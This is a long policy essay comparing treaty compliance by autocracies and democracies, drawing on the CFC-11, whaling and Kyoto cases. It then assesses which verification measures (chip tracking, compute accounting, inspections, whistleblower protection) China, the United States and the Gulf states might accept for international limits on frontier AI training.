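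Secret violations of arms treaties have come overwhelmingly from autocracies, as sceptics say. Unequal scrutiny probably exaggerates the difference between autocracies and democracies, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it, and no known democratic violation comes close to the Soviet germ programme or Syria's hidden sarin. It would still be wrong to conclude that a typical autocracy will cheat.

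The nuclear record partly supports the second view, because autocracies dominated by a single leader are the most likely to seek a bomb. It gives much less reason to trust collective leaderships to keep promises that nobody can check. Before signing an AI agreement, a foreign government could use signs of personal rule to judge how tempted its partner will be to break it, but it should not accept a strong politburo as a substitute for inspections.

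The comparison between the two Soviet treaties, the first years of the Iran deal, and the Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate all suggest that verification helps. North Korea shows its limits. Within months of the country's first declaration in 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It refused a special inspection, and the board found it in non-compliance in April 1993. A deal in 1994 froze its reactor for eight years, but North Korea started a secret enrichment programme, expelled the inspectors and built a bomb. The violations were detected, but no other government was willing to impose penalties severe enough to stop it.

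North Korea took more than 13 years to get from its first false declaration to a nuclear test, whereas an AI developer could finish a prohibited training run within months of expelling inspectors. Members of an AI agreement would therefore have to decide in advance what to do on the day inspectors lost access, instead of waiting for proof of what happened afterwards.

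## Their record under environmental treaties

Environmental treaties, like a limit on AI training, have to restrain companies as well as the state, whereas arms treaties mostly restrain armies and state laboratories. An autocracy that means to keep its promise can still fail if it doesn't control its own firms, and other governments would want to respond differently to that failure than to deliberate deceit by the state.

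### Promises and emissions

Democracies join more environmental treaties than autocracies do. *Do democracies exhibit stronger international environmental commitment?* (Neumayer, 2002) compared up to 175 countries on four agreements that many governments had not yet joined around 2000: the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, an amendment that tightened the rules on ozone-depleting substances, and treaties on hazardous chemicals and on genetically modified organisms. The study left out treaties that nearly every country had joined, because membership in those often requires nothing of a country.

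After controlling for income and population, Neumayer found that countries rated "not free" by the US organisation Freedom House were 42 percentage points less likely than "free" ones to have signed the Kyoto Protocol. Outside the rich democracies, a "not free" country had an estimated 3% chance of having joined all four agreements, compared with 28% for a "free" one. Only for the chemicals treaty was there no clear difference between the two groups. Three other measures of democracy gave broadly similar results.

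One of Neumayer's measures, reporting under the convention on trade in endangered species, comes closer to compliance. The convention requires regular reports from its members, who had on average met about 70% of this duty by 1997. The rate for "not free" countries was about 23 percentage points lower than for "free" countries of similar income and size. A government can file every report and still let ivory through its ports, so reporting rates are weak evidence about smuggling. But inspectors usually start from what a government declares, and inspectors under an AI agreement would also lack that starting point if members didn't send in their declarations.

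Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, studied climate policy in 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 and measured promises separately from results. Their commitment index, which runs from 0 to 1, records whether and how fast a country ratified the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, whether it submitted its latest national report on time, and how often it paid its dues on time. Moving from China's level of democracy to Canada's raised the index by about 0.19, after controls for income, trade and other factors.

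The link with emissions was much weaker. The same move improved a country's score for emissions per person by only about 0.06, and it made no clear difference to whether emissions were rising or falling. On a third measure, which takes a country's income into account, more democratic countries did worse. Rich and democratic countries were especially likely to score better on promises than on emissions.

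Neumayer's explanation is that voters can easily see whether their government has signed a treaty. Emissions respond slowly to policy and depend on economic growth and the fuels a country already uses, so voters find it hard to blame anyone for them. North Korea shows that emissions may be a poor measure of policy. It scored low on commitment, but its emissions per person fell by 4.6% a year from 1990 to 2004, while its economy was collapsing.

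Bättig and Bernauer add that politicians tend to play down how hard a promise is to carry out, hoping that voters won't notice in time to punish them. They also found that democracies did worse at restraining emissions from transport, but not from electricity and heat. A government can regulate a few dozen power stations more easily than millions of drivers who vote. Large data centres are more like power stations, so a democracy might find a limit on AI training easier to enforce than a climate target.

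These results count against the idea that elected leaders promise only what they can deliver, at least where outcomes take decades to appear. They don't show that democracies broke treaties, because the study did not measure compliance with Kyoto targets, which most autocracies did not have.

Neither study reports how often governments cheat. In the nuclear record, reported violations gave a rough estimate of fewer than one in ten autocracies, but no comparable count exists for environmental treaties. The evidence is therefore limited to individual cases, and the best documented recent one took place in China.

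### How scientists noticed the missing CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to make the bubbles in insulating foam. The gas slowly leaks out and destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. China agreed in 1999 to close its CFC plants in return for $150 million from a fund that richer members pay into. According to China's State Council, the country has since phased out 280,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, about half the total for all developing countries.

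Scientists can estimate the world's emissions of CFC-11 from its concentration in clean air far from any factory. The gas lasts about 57.5 years in the atmosphere, so natural processes remove roughly 1.7% of it each year. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by only 0.85% a year, so leaks were replacing about half of that loss. The decline should have sped up as old foam ran out of gas to leak, but by 2015–2017 it had slowed to 0.4% a year, which means emissions were replacing about three-quarters of the loss.

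Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. They then considered explanations other than new production. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise, but could not explain why the gap between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. Demolition of old buildings was also an unlikely cause, because the rate at which old foam released its gas would have had to double in 15 years, and emissions in the United States, where much of that foam is, had been falling.

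The remaining explanation was new, secret production. Air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii suggested that it was in eastern Asia. After 2012, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also tended to contain more of two other industrial chemicals that the region emits in large amounts.

In June 2018, a month after the study appeared, UNEP (2018), the UN's environment programme, noted that the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had both pointed to factories in China. In July, EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces. Traders told EIA that most of China's foam industry still used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. They may have exaggerated, since traders have reason to tell a possible customer that the practice is common.

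In 2019 the atmospheric scientist Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the excess to eastern China. They used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two island stations that often receive air from China, and weather models to work out where polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, roughly 40% to 60% of the global rise, and the increase was mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021), from NOAA, the US government's atmospheric research agency, gives the same estimate of the increase in tonnes, plus or minus 4,000.

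The source of the rest is less clear because large parts of the world have no station nearby. *CIRES and NOAA research shows banned CFC emissions came from three regions* (Symonds, 2022) reports that a later study attributed the rise to three regions of Asia, not just eastern China.

### China's response

According to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, Chinese officials at first played down the problem and denied that there was a gap in regulation. An embassy spokesperson said inspectors had checked 19 foam manufacturers and one business cluster and found only one firm using CFC-11. Six investigations were still open at the time.

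The government then ran a much larger campaign, which it described to the treaty's other members in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). In July 2018 the environment ministry demolished two secret factories, one of them behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning. It destroyed a third in 2019. Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000). The next summer they inspected another 656 and found suspicious samples at 37.

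The ministry also targeted carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 plants in China produced it, all as a by-product of other chemicals. From June 2019 the ministry stationed inspectors at those plants in two-week shifts, and it ordered the plants to install meters that record output continuously. This was probably a better plan than searching for hidden workshops one by one, because every CFC-11 producer needed the chemical and few plants could supply it. Tracking AI chips, which also have few suppliers, would work in much the same way.

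Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that the region's CFC-11 emissions fell from 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017 to about 5,000 by 2019, back to their level before 2013. Global emissions also dropped, from about 70,000 tonnes to 52,000. The decline seems to have lasted. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found that China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, fell by 72% between 2016 and 2024. Their 2024 data came from three stations inside China.

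The crackdown may not explain the whole decline, part of which may have begun before the scandal broke in May 2018. NOAA's figures suggest that production in eastern China was already shrinking in 2017–2018. The damage will also continue after the illegal production ends. NOAA estimates that foam and other products in eastern China held about 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 in 2019 than before 2013, and most of this will leak out over the coming decades.

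### Did Beijing know?

Nothing published so far suggests that China's leaders ordered or wanted this production. The profits went to foam makers and small chemical plants, and the owners hid their factories from inspectors. The government had taken foreign money to close the industry and had little to gain from a few thousand tonnes of cheap foaming agent. The government acted within months after foreigners published the evidence.

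China's government had still enforced the ban poorly before that. China Daily reports that the authorities uncovered 24 cases of illegal manufacturing of ozone-depleting substances between 2010 and the first half of 2018, along with cases of illegal use and sale. In the cases involving CFC-11, they seized 84 tonnes of it. The extra emissions from eastern China in a single year were more than 80 times that amount. Officials knew that some firms were cheating, but either failed to see how many or did not try very hard to find out. Some local officials may have protected the firms, as city governments did when they falsified air-pollution readings, but there is no good evidence on this.

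The three sites demolished in China's crackdown together held 43 tonnes of CFC-11 and about 250 tonnes of raw material, far too little to explain 75,000 tonnes in new products. Most of the producers probably shut down on their own when the risk of being caught rose, or officials closed them without announcing it. A foreign government therefore could not have judged China's compliance from the list of raids, and the air samples were much better evidence.

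Scientists could detect the gas without China's permission because it drifted to Hawaii, South Korea and Japan. From the samples, they could trace it to provinces but not to individual factories. Identifying the factories required reporters who could reach company staff willing to talk, and Chinese police had to close them. Emissions began to rise around 2013 and the first study came out in 2018, a gap in which developers could train several generations of AI models.

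### When the state kept two sets of books

Soviet whaling was a different kind of violation because the state itself caught the whales and falsified the reports. The Soviet Union belonged to the International Whaling Commission, which set catch limits and protected some species completely. Each country's own inspectors sailed with its fleets and reported the catch.

The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham have used Soviet industry records to reconstruct how many whales Soviet fleets killed. The fleets killed about 534,000 whales between 1948 and 1979 but reported only about 355,000. The fleets left out a much larger share of the protected species they killed. In the southern hemisphere, they killed more than 48,000 humpbacks and reported 2,710.

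The fleets did this to meet the Soviet plan's production targets, which were based on the size of the catch. Crews earned bonuses for exceeding the targets, even though the country had little use for much of the meat and the ships often threw most of a carcass away. The fleets sent accurate figures to the ministry in Moscow, which kept them secret and gave false ones to the commission.

Humpback whales off Australia and New Zealand almost disappeared in the early 1960s, after Soviet ships had killed about 25,000 of them in two seasons, and whaling stations on shore had to close. Foreign scientists could see that the catches governments had reported were too small to explain the collapse, but nobody could prove who had killed the whales. Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, revealed the Soviet killings at a conference of marine biologists in Texas in November 1993, two years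 after the Soviet Union fell. Some of the scientists who had sailed with the Soviet fleets had secretly kept copies of the real catch records.

International observers did more to curb illegal whaling than suspicion had. Governments had discussed putting foreign observers on whaling ships since the 1950s but did not start until 1972. The large illegal catches mostly stopped then, although some false reporting continued. Observers were probably not the only reason, because whales had become scarce and there was less to gain from cheating. Moreover, the Soviet Union and Japan observed each other's ships in the North Pacific, and both had reasons not to look too closely.

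Like the Soviet germ weapons programme, this case counts against the idea that collective leadership makes an autocracy trustworthy. The falsification began under Stalin but continued under Khrushchev and Brezhnev, whose colleagues had more power to restrain them.

### A democracy in the same ocean

Japan hunted whales in the North Pacific at the same time, under the same rules. One rule barred factory ships from taking sperm whales shorter than 11.6 metres, a length females rarely reach. In a 2015 paper, Ivashchenko and Clapham compared Japan's official figures for 1968 and 1969 with the secret Soviet records, which were accurate because Moscow needed them for planning.

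| Female sperm whales, 1968–1969 | Number | At or above the legal length |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, as reported to the commission | 1,568 | 97% |
| Soviet Union, from secret records | 12,578 | 7% |

The two fleets were hunting the same animals, so Japan's figures are not credible. Its ships probably killed many small females and either overstated their length or did not report them. Former whalers have also described false records at Japan's coastal stations. Japan had free elections and a free press throughout, but neither exposed the fraud at the time.

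The known Soviet deception was far larger, and the Soviet government organised it. Japanese companies seem to have falsified their own figures while officials failed to stop them, which makes the Japanese case more like China's CFC-11 case than Soviet whaling. In both the Japanese and Chinese cases, the companies profited, the national government reported wrong figures, and its inspectors missed or ignored the problem.

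Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada agreed to cut its average emissions for 2008–2012 to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2010 they were about 17% above it. In December 2011 the government announced that it would leave the protocol, saying that compliance would cost about $14 billion. It left before anyone could formally judge whether it had met its target. Canada had published its emissions figures, so the other members knew exactly how far it had missed, but they could not make it comply.

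### Russia asks for more time

Russia counted as a developed country under the Montreal Protocol, so it had to stop making CFCs by the start of 1996. In 1995, with its economy in deep trouble, it told the other members that it could not meet the deadline.

The members kept Russia in the treaty but asked for a timetable and yearly data, restricted its exports of the chemicals, and linked financial help to progress. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, paid to convert factories that used CFCs. A group of donor governments then paid Russia's seven producers to close, and they stopped production in December 2000, almost five years late. Meanwhile, smugglers had sold Russian CFCs to companies in the United States and Europe, where legal supplies had become expensive.

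Russia held competitive elections in the 1990s, but experts disagree about whether it was a democracy, so it is more useful as evidence about poor countries than about autocracies. A government that can't afford to comply has a reason to say so if it expects help, and a reason to hide the problem if it expects only punishment.

### Why some violations ended sooner

| Case | Who gained | How outsiders could tell | What ended it |
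|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in China | Foam makers and hidden factories | Air samples taken abroad | Raids, control of raw materials |
| Soviet whaling | State fleets and their ministry | No proof until 1993 | Mostly foreign observers and a shortage of whales |
| Japanese whaling | Whaling companies | No proof for decades | Unclear |
| Russian CFCs | Factories and their customers | Russia said so | Foreign money and a timetable |
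| Canadian emissions | Energy producers and users | Canada published the figures | Canada left the treaty |

The type of government does not explain these cases well. Autocracy probably made the Soviet fraud larger and easier to hide, since a free press might have found some of the hundreds of sailors who had seen it. But Chinese and Japanese companies cheated in much the same way, and a democracy abandoned the most expensive commitment in the table.

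Who profited from a violation mattered more. When only private firms profit, foreign evidence can help the government enforce its own rules. China's environment ministry, for example, could use the air samples to justify a campaign that other officials might have resisted. When the state profits, such evidence exposes the government, which then has a reason to deny it and to hide the next violation better.

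Cost also affected compliance. Most users of CFCs could switch to other chemicals at a modest price, so governments lost little by enforcing the ban. Even then, the price difference was enough to tempt Chinese foam makers to use the banned chemical. Foreign money had paid to close the old plants but had not made the legal chemicals as cheap. Canada's commitments under Kyoto were much more expensive to meet, and it stood to gain little in return.

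A limit on frontier AI would be harder to enforce than the CFC ban on most of these counts. A developer that gave up a larger training run would have no cheap substitute, and a secret run releases no gas that a station in another country can measure. In China and the Gulf, the government may also want the most capable model as much as the company does. If it does, a secret training run would resemble Soviet whaling more than the CFC-11 factories, and evidence from abroad would give the government no reason to stop it unless other countries imposed a penalty.

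## Whether closed states would admit checks on AI

Foreign scientists traced CFC-11 emissions to eastern China using air samples taken abroad, but an AI training run leaves much less evidence outside the country where it happens. Most checks on AI therefore need some help from the host government. Some require the government only to provide a list of chips, while others would require it to let foreign inspectors enter a data centre or question its staff.

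Researchers usually sort these checks by how they work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent methods: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors for things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections would count as oversight, cryptographic evidence as proof, and monitoring devices as infrastructure. A closed government is likely to care more about how much access each check would give foreigners.

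### Checks that need no permission

Satellite images can show a large data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which is enough to estimate its size. Electricity use limits how much computing the site can do, since a site that draws 100 megawatts cannot run a gigawatt's worth of chips. But training a new model can look much the same from outside as serving an existing one to millions of users.

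Tracking chip sales is probably more useful than searching for secret data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips because few companies make them and developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites. But sales records miss smuggled chips, and foreign sellers' records don't cover the chips China makes itself.

Outsiders can also test any model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Many leading Chinese models are open like this, and the US government's testing centre evaluated several of DeepSeek's in 2025. Such tests reveal nothing about models that a company keeps private.

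Intelligence agencies can look for all of this and more. But their evidence is hard to show to anyone else, and a government that learns of a violation from a spy may prefer to stay silent.

### Declarations and devices

If a state consented to only limited checks, operators could declare their chips and their largest computing jobs. Such self-reporting does not replace outside checks, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Even an honest developer may not know what to report. For example, Hugging Face contained a break-in on its platform five days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*.

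Compute accounting is one way to check a declaration. The operator records what its chips did, and a verifier confirms as much of the record as possible, then calculates whether the unconfirmed time would be enough for a prohibited run. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100. A prohibited run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier confirmed 90% of them, the rest would cover only about a tenth of the run.

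Larger sites need much more precise accounting. The roughly two million H100 equivalents planned for the first phase in Abu Dhabi would provide 48 million chip-hours a day. If a verifier failed to account for 1% of that time, the missing time would be enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations about every two weeks.

A verifier can check records by re-running parts of a declared job and comparing the results. If 5% of the entries were false, re-running 50 chosen at random would expose at least one false entry about 92% of the time. But re-running requires the developer's code and data, so both countries would have to trust the computers used not to leak them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists mutually trusted data centres for this purpose among the projects that countries would have to start early.

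Cryptography may reduce how much a country must reveal. An article in Lawfare explains that one country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that it used the right program and data, while revealing only the result. Today's chips may not be secure enough for this when a determined government controls the building they are in. The tests themselves are also immature, so even a perfect proof that a model passed one might be weak evidence that the model is safe.

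Other methods would reveal even less. A chip could help prove its location by responding to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Engineers could also limit how quickly data moves between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but training across groups would be inefficient because it requires exchanging much more data. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the developer's code.

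Most of this hardware is not ready. By mid-2026 the most advanced monitoring work consisted of small pilots. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the engineering firm Amodo, which has a commercial interest in the field's success, describes its own system for a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack holds a tiny fraction of the chips on a large campus. The paper also describes a project by the startup Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

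### Inspectors and staff

Physical inspections need the most consent but little new technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also start quickly, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Arms inspectors can sometimes settle a narrow question with a physical measurement. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). No comparable instrument can show whether an AI model is dangerous, which is another reason to limit something countable, such as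 compute.

| Access needed | Checks | Ready now? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Satellite images, power estimates, chip sales, tests of open models | Yes | Cannot show what a data centre is computing |
| Declarations | Lists of chips and large jobs | Yes | Depend on honest and complete records |
| Devices | Sensors, traffic readers, secure chips, limits on data transfer | Small pilots | Need more research and could leak secrets |
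| Entry to sites | Chip counts, cameras | Yes | Cover only the sites inspectors can visit |
| Access to staff | Interviews, whistleblower programmes | Yes | Staff may be afraid to speak |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, but that verifying others would require major investment. Getting political consent is therefore the more immediate obstacle to simple limits, while for more detailed ones it is developing the technology.

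### How checks combine

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose three checks catch 30%, 40% and 50% of violations. If they work independently, the probability that all three miss a violation is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so together they catch 79%.

The three checks catch far fewer violations if they all rely on records that the host controls. For example, the checks might use electricity bills, a chip inventory and a log of computing jobs, all supplied by the operator. If the operator falsifies all three records in 80% of violations, every check fails in those cases. The checks catch 79% of the other 20%, or about 16% of all violations, which is below the 25% that was enough to deter cheating in the earlier example.

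Adding one independent source that catches 30% of violations would raise the total share caught from 16% to 41%. The source might be a foreign chip seller's records or an employee who can safely talk to inspectors. A closed government could therefore accept many checks and still reveal little if they all depended on its own paperwork.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If three independent checks each had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest government, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one of them did. An agreement would need a way to resolve these alarms before they became public.

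### Secrecy in China

China's secrecy laws give officials wide discretion over what foreigners may learn. The government expanded its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to "national security and interests", and it broadened its state secrets law in 2024. Satellite observation is unaffected, but other outside research has become harder. In 2023, Chinese database companies restricted foreign users' access to some corporate records and academic papers.

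Limits on sending data abroad would hinder both declarations and monitoring devices. A 2021 law forbids anyone in China to give locally stored data to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and the government would probably want similar control over data sent to treaty inspectors. Chinese officials also distrust foreign hardware. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking the location of exported chips, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. The episode suggests that China would reject monitoring devices designed only by Americans.

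Foreign inspectors have gained access to Chinese records despite secrecy rules. For more than a decade, China stopped American regulators from inspecting Chinese accounting firms that audited companies listed in New York, partly on the grounds that the files might contain state secrets. In 2020 the US Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022. American inspectors reviewed files in Hong Kong that autumn, and their agency reported in December that it had received full access.

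This case shows that China's government can admit inspectors when refusing would do enough harm. But a retailer's accounts are less sensitive than a frontier model, and some companies avoided the inspections. In August 2022, five large state-owned firms announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, possibly to keep inspectors from seeing their files.

Party control could make inspections easier to arrange but harder to trust. The leadership could order a company to open its data centre immediately, without going to court. It could also decide which employees the inspectors met, and those employees would know that the Party influences their careers and controls the courts.

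Staff are much less likely to expose violations where whistleblowers have weak protection. Suppose 100 people know about a secret training run. If each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 10%. China encourages employees to report some dangers, such as unsafe workplaces, to its own officials, but it could treat a report to foreign inspectors as espionage. Even warning colleagues can be risky. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling other doctors about a new illness. An AI agreement would need a legal exemption for people who talk to inspectors, and staff would have to trust it.

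### Secrecy in the United States

American companies and officials would resist many of the same checks. Developers do not want rivals to see their models, data or training methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine how companies use models internally, protect their information and make decisions about safety. Companies reveal little of this to Americans and would be more reluctant to show it to a Chinese inspector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that leading AI companies have sometimes suppressed whistleblowers.

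Military and intelligence work brings further secrecy. The US government defines a "covered frontier model" partly by a classified test of hacking ability, so foreign inspectors could not see the standard used to identify the most important models. Congress might restrict foreign inspections of AI, as it did for chemical weapons. Its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

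Some information is less sensitive than companies claim. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most frontier developers in both countries probably already understand the industry's general technical trends. Publishing information about these trends would therefore probably not change who is ahead. It would help governments judge how quickly AI is advancing, but not whether a particular company had broken a limit.

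### What the Gulf states accept in return for chips

The closest precedent for foreign checks on an autocracy's AI industry is the set of conditions on American chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Varma, in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, dates their start to 2024, when Microsoft announced its investment in G42. The two firms signed a binding agreement on security and the responsible use of AI after consulting their governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board and said Microsoft could seek penalties through arbitration in London. The companies did not publish the agreement, and Microsoft would have damaged its own investment by reporting a serious violation.

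The US government took a more direct role in November 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the department promised continuous monitoring. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called this a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish the requirements. It estimated that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips, so each company's allowance would fill about 7% of a one-gigawatt site.

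In July 2026 the United States relaxed its chip export rules for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies receive advanced chips there without a licence. An American export control officer stationed in the UAE works with local authorities to stop buyers from diverting sensitive goods to other countries. The rule does not require G42 to undergo safety audits or report publicly on its conduct.

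G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government decides otherwise. By then, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what counts as becoming an American company. The deadline gives the US government another chance to set conditions, but the government can also renew the approval without explaining how well G42 has complied.

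Politics seems to have influenced the decision at least as much as G42's record. The rule includes praise for the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the UAE is the only country in its new export category that does not belong to any of the multilateral export control groups. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same status. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump cryptocurrency company. A government that wants to sell chips or reward an ally may not look hard for violations.

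Another rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires data centres to investigate whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, because companies can rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. The bureau also threatens to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. The requirement probably covers G42 too, since the UAE rule does not override controls on how buyers use chips.

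| Arrangement | Who checks | What they check | What the Gulf side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Microsoft | Security and responsible use | Investment and technology |
| Export approvals, November 2025 | US Commerce Department | Security and reporting | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each for G42 and Humain |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | US and UAE officials | Diversion of chips | Licence-free chips for G42 until April 2027 |
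| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Data centres and chip sellers, under US supervision | Chinese ownership of customers | Continued access to chips |

None of these arrangements appears to have produced a public finding on whether G42 or Humain complied. The US government may know a great deal about their data centres, but China or a future treaty body could not use that knowledge to judge whether the UAE was keeping a promise.

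The Gulf arrangements still show that ruling families will accept foreign scrutiny of companies they control if they get something valuable in return. But the known checks cover where chips are, who uses them and how well they are protected. None requires G42 or Humain to show how large its training runs are or what its models can do.

### Why the bargain may not work with China

The United States can offer the Gulf states chips they cannot easily get elsewhere. It already restricts China's access to the best chips, so threatening to withhold them would put less pressure on Chinese leaders. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes how China is developing every level of AI technology, from chips and computing infrastructure upwards. Progress on chips would make the American offer even less attractive to China.

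*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that better checks on how buyers use chips could replace some bans on selling them. China might accept monitoring in return for more chips, at least while it is short of them. But American officials would have to believe that the monitoring worked before they lifted those bans, and Chinese leaders would have to accept that the United States could cut off supplies later.

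The Gulf arrangements are also one-sided. American officials check Emirati and Saudi companies, but neither country has the right to inspect American data centres. China would almost certainly demand equal access, so the missile treaties with the Soviet Union, which required the United States to accept inspections too, are a better model for China.

Chinese scholars have started to discuss which checks might be acceptable. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that China and the United States should not wait for political trust before working on verification. Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University, wants independent, continuous and jointly designed checks, including tamper-evident records and tests that outsiders can repeat. Dong also complains that American institutions wrote most of the current standards for American products. Shih and colleagues call for more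 research and testing, and for discussions with officials and companies. These scholars do not speak for the government, but their work shows that verification is an acceptable subject for public debate in China.

### Which checks look acceptable now

Governments can already use satellite images, chip sales and tests of open models without anyone's agreement. Company safety tests are the next easiest step. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and G42 already have frameworks that call for such tests. The United States and China could agree on some test methods and each run the tests on its own models, in line with Sheehan's idea of making AI safer in parallel. They could use an incident channel to warn each other when a test revealed a shared danger. Neither country could prove that the other had run the tests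 honestly, but both would learn how to run them.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia would probably accept more checks. When G42's approval comes up for renewal in April 2027, the United States could ask the company to declare every training run above an agreed size and to let inspectors compare that list with the site's chips and power use. The United States could attach the same conditions to Humain's purchases. Much of the equipment in Abu Dhabi will serve American companies, which could provide their own records. The US government could also publish a short annual finding on compliance without revealing how G42 or Humain protects its buildings. The main obstacle may be American reluctance to delay the sales.

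A joint experiment with China looks more realistic than inspections of working data centres. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out ways of verifying a treaty that neither country had yet ratified. The United States and China could similarly build a small cluster of chips and let both sides try to defeat its monitoring devices. The cluster would run a published model, so no company would have to expose a secret one. IFP, a US think tank, recommends using the official US-China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures, and this experiment would fit that purpose.

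More ambitious agreements need access that neither the United States nor China has offered. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the two countries lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research until developers can build far more capable AI safely. To verify these restrictions, foreigners would have to track chips across both countries and check what the largest data centres were being used for. Until monitoring devices improve, that would probably require regular visits by inspectors and private interviews with staff. American companies would resist such access, and Chinese secrecy law could make it a crime.
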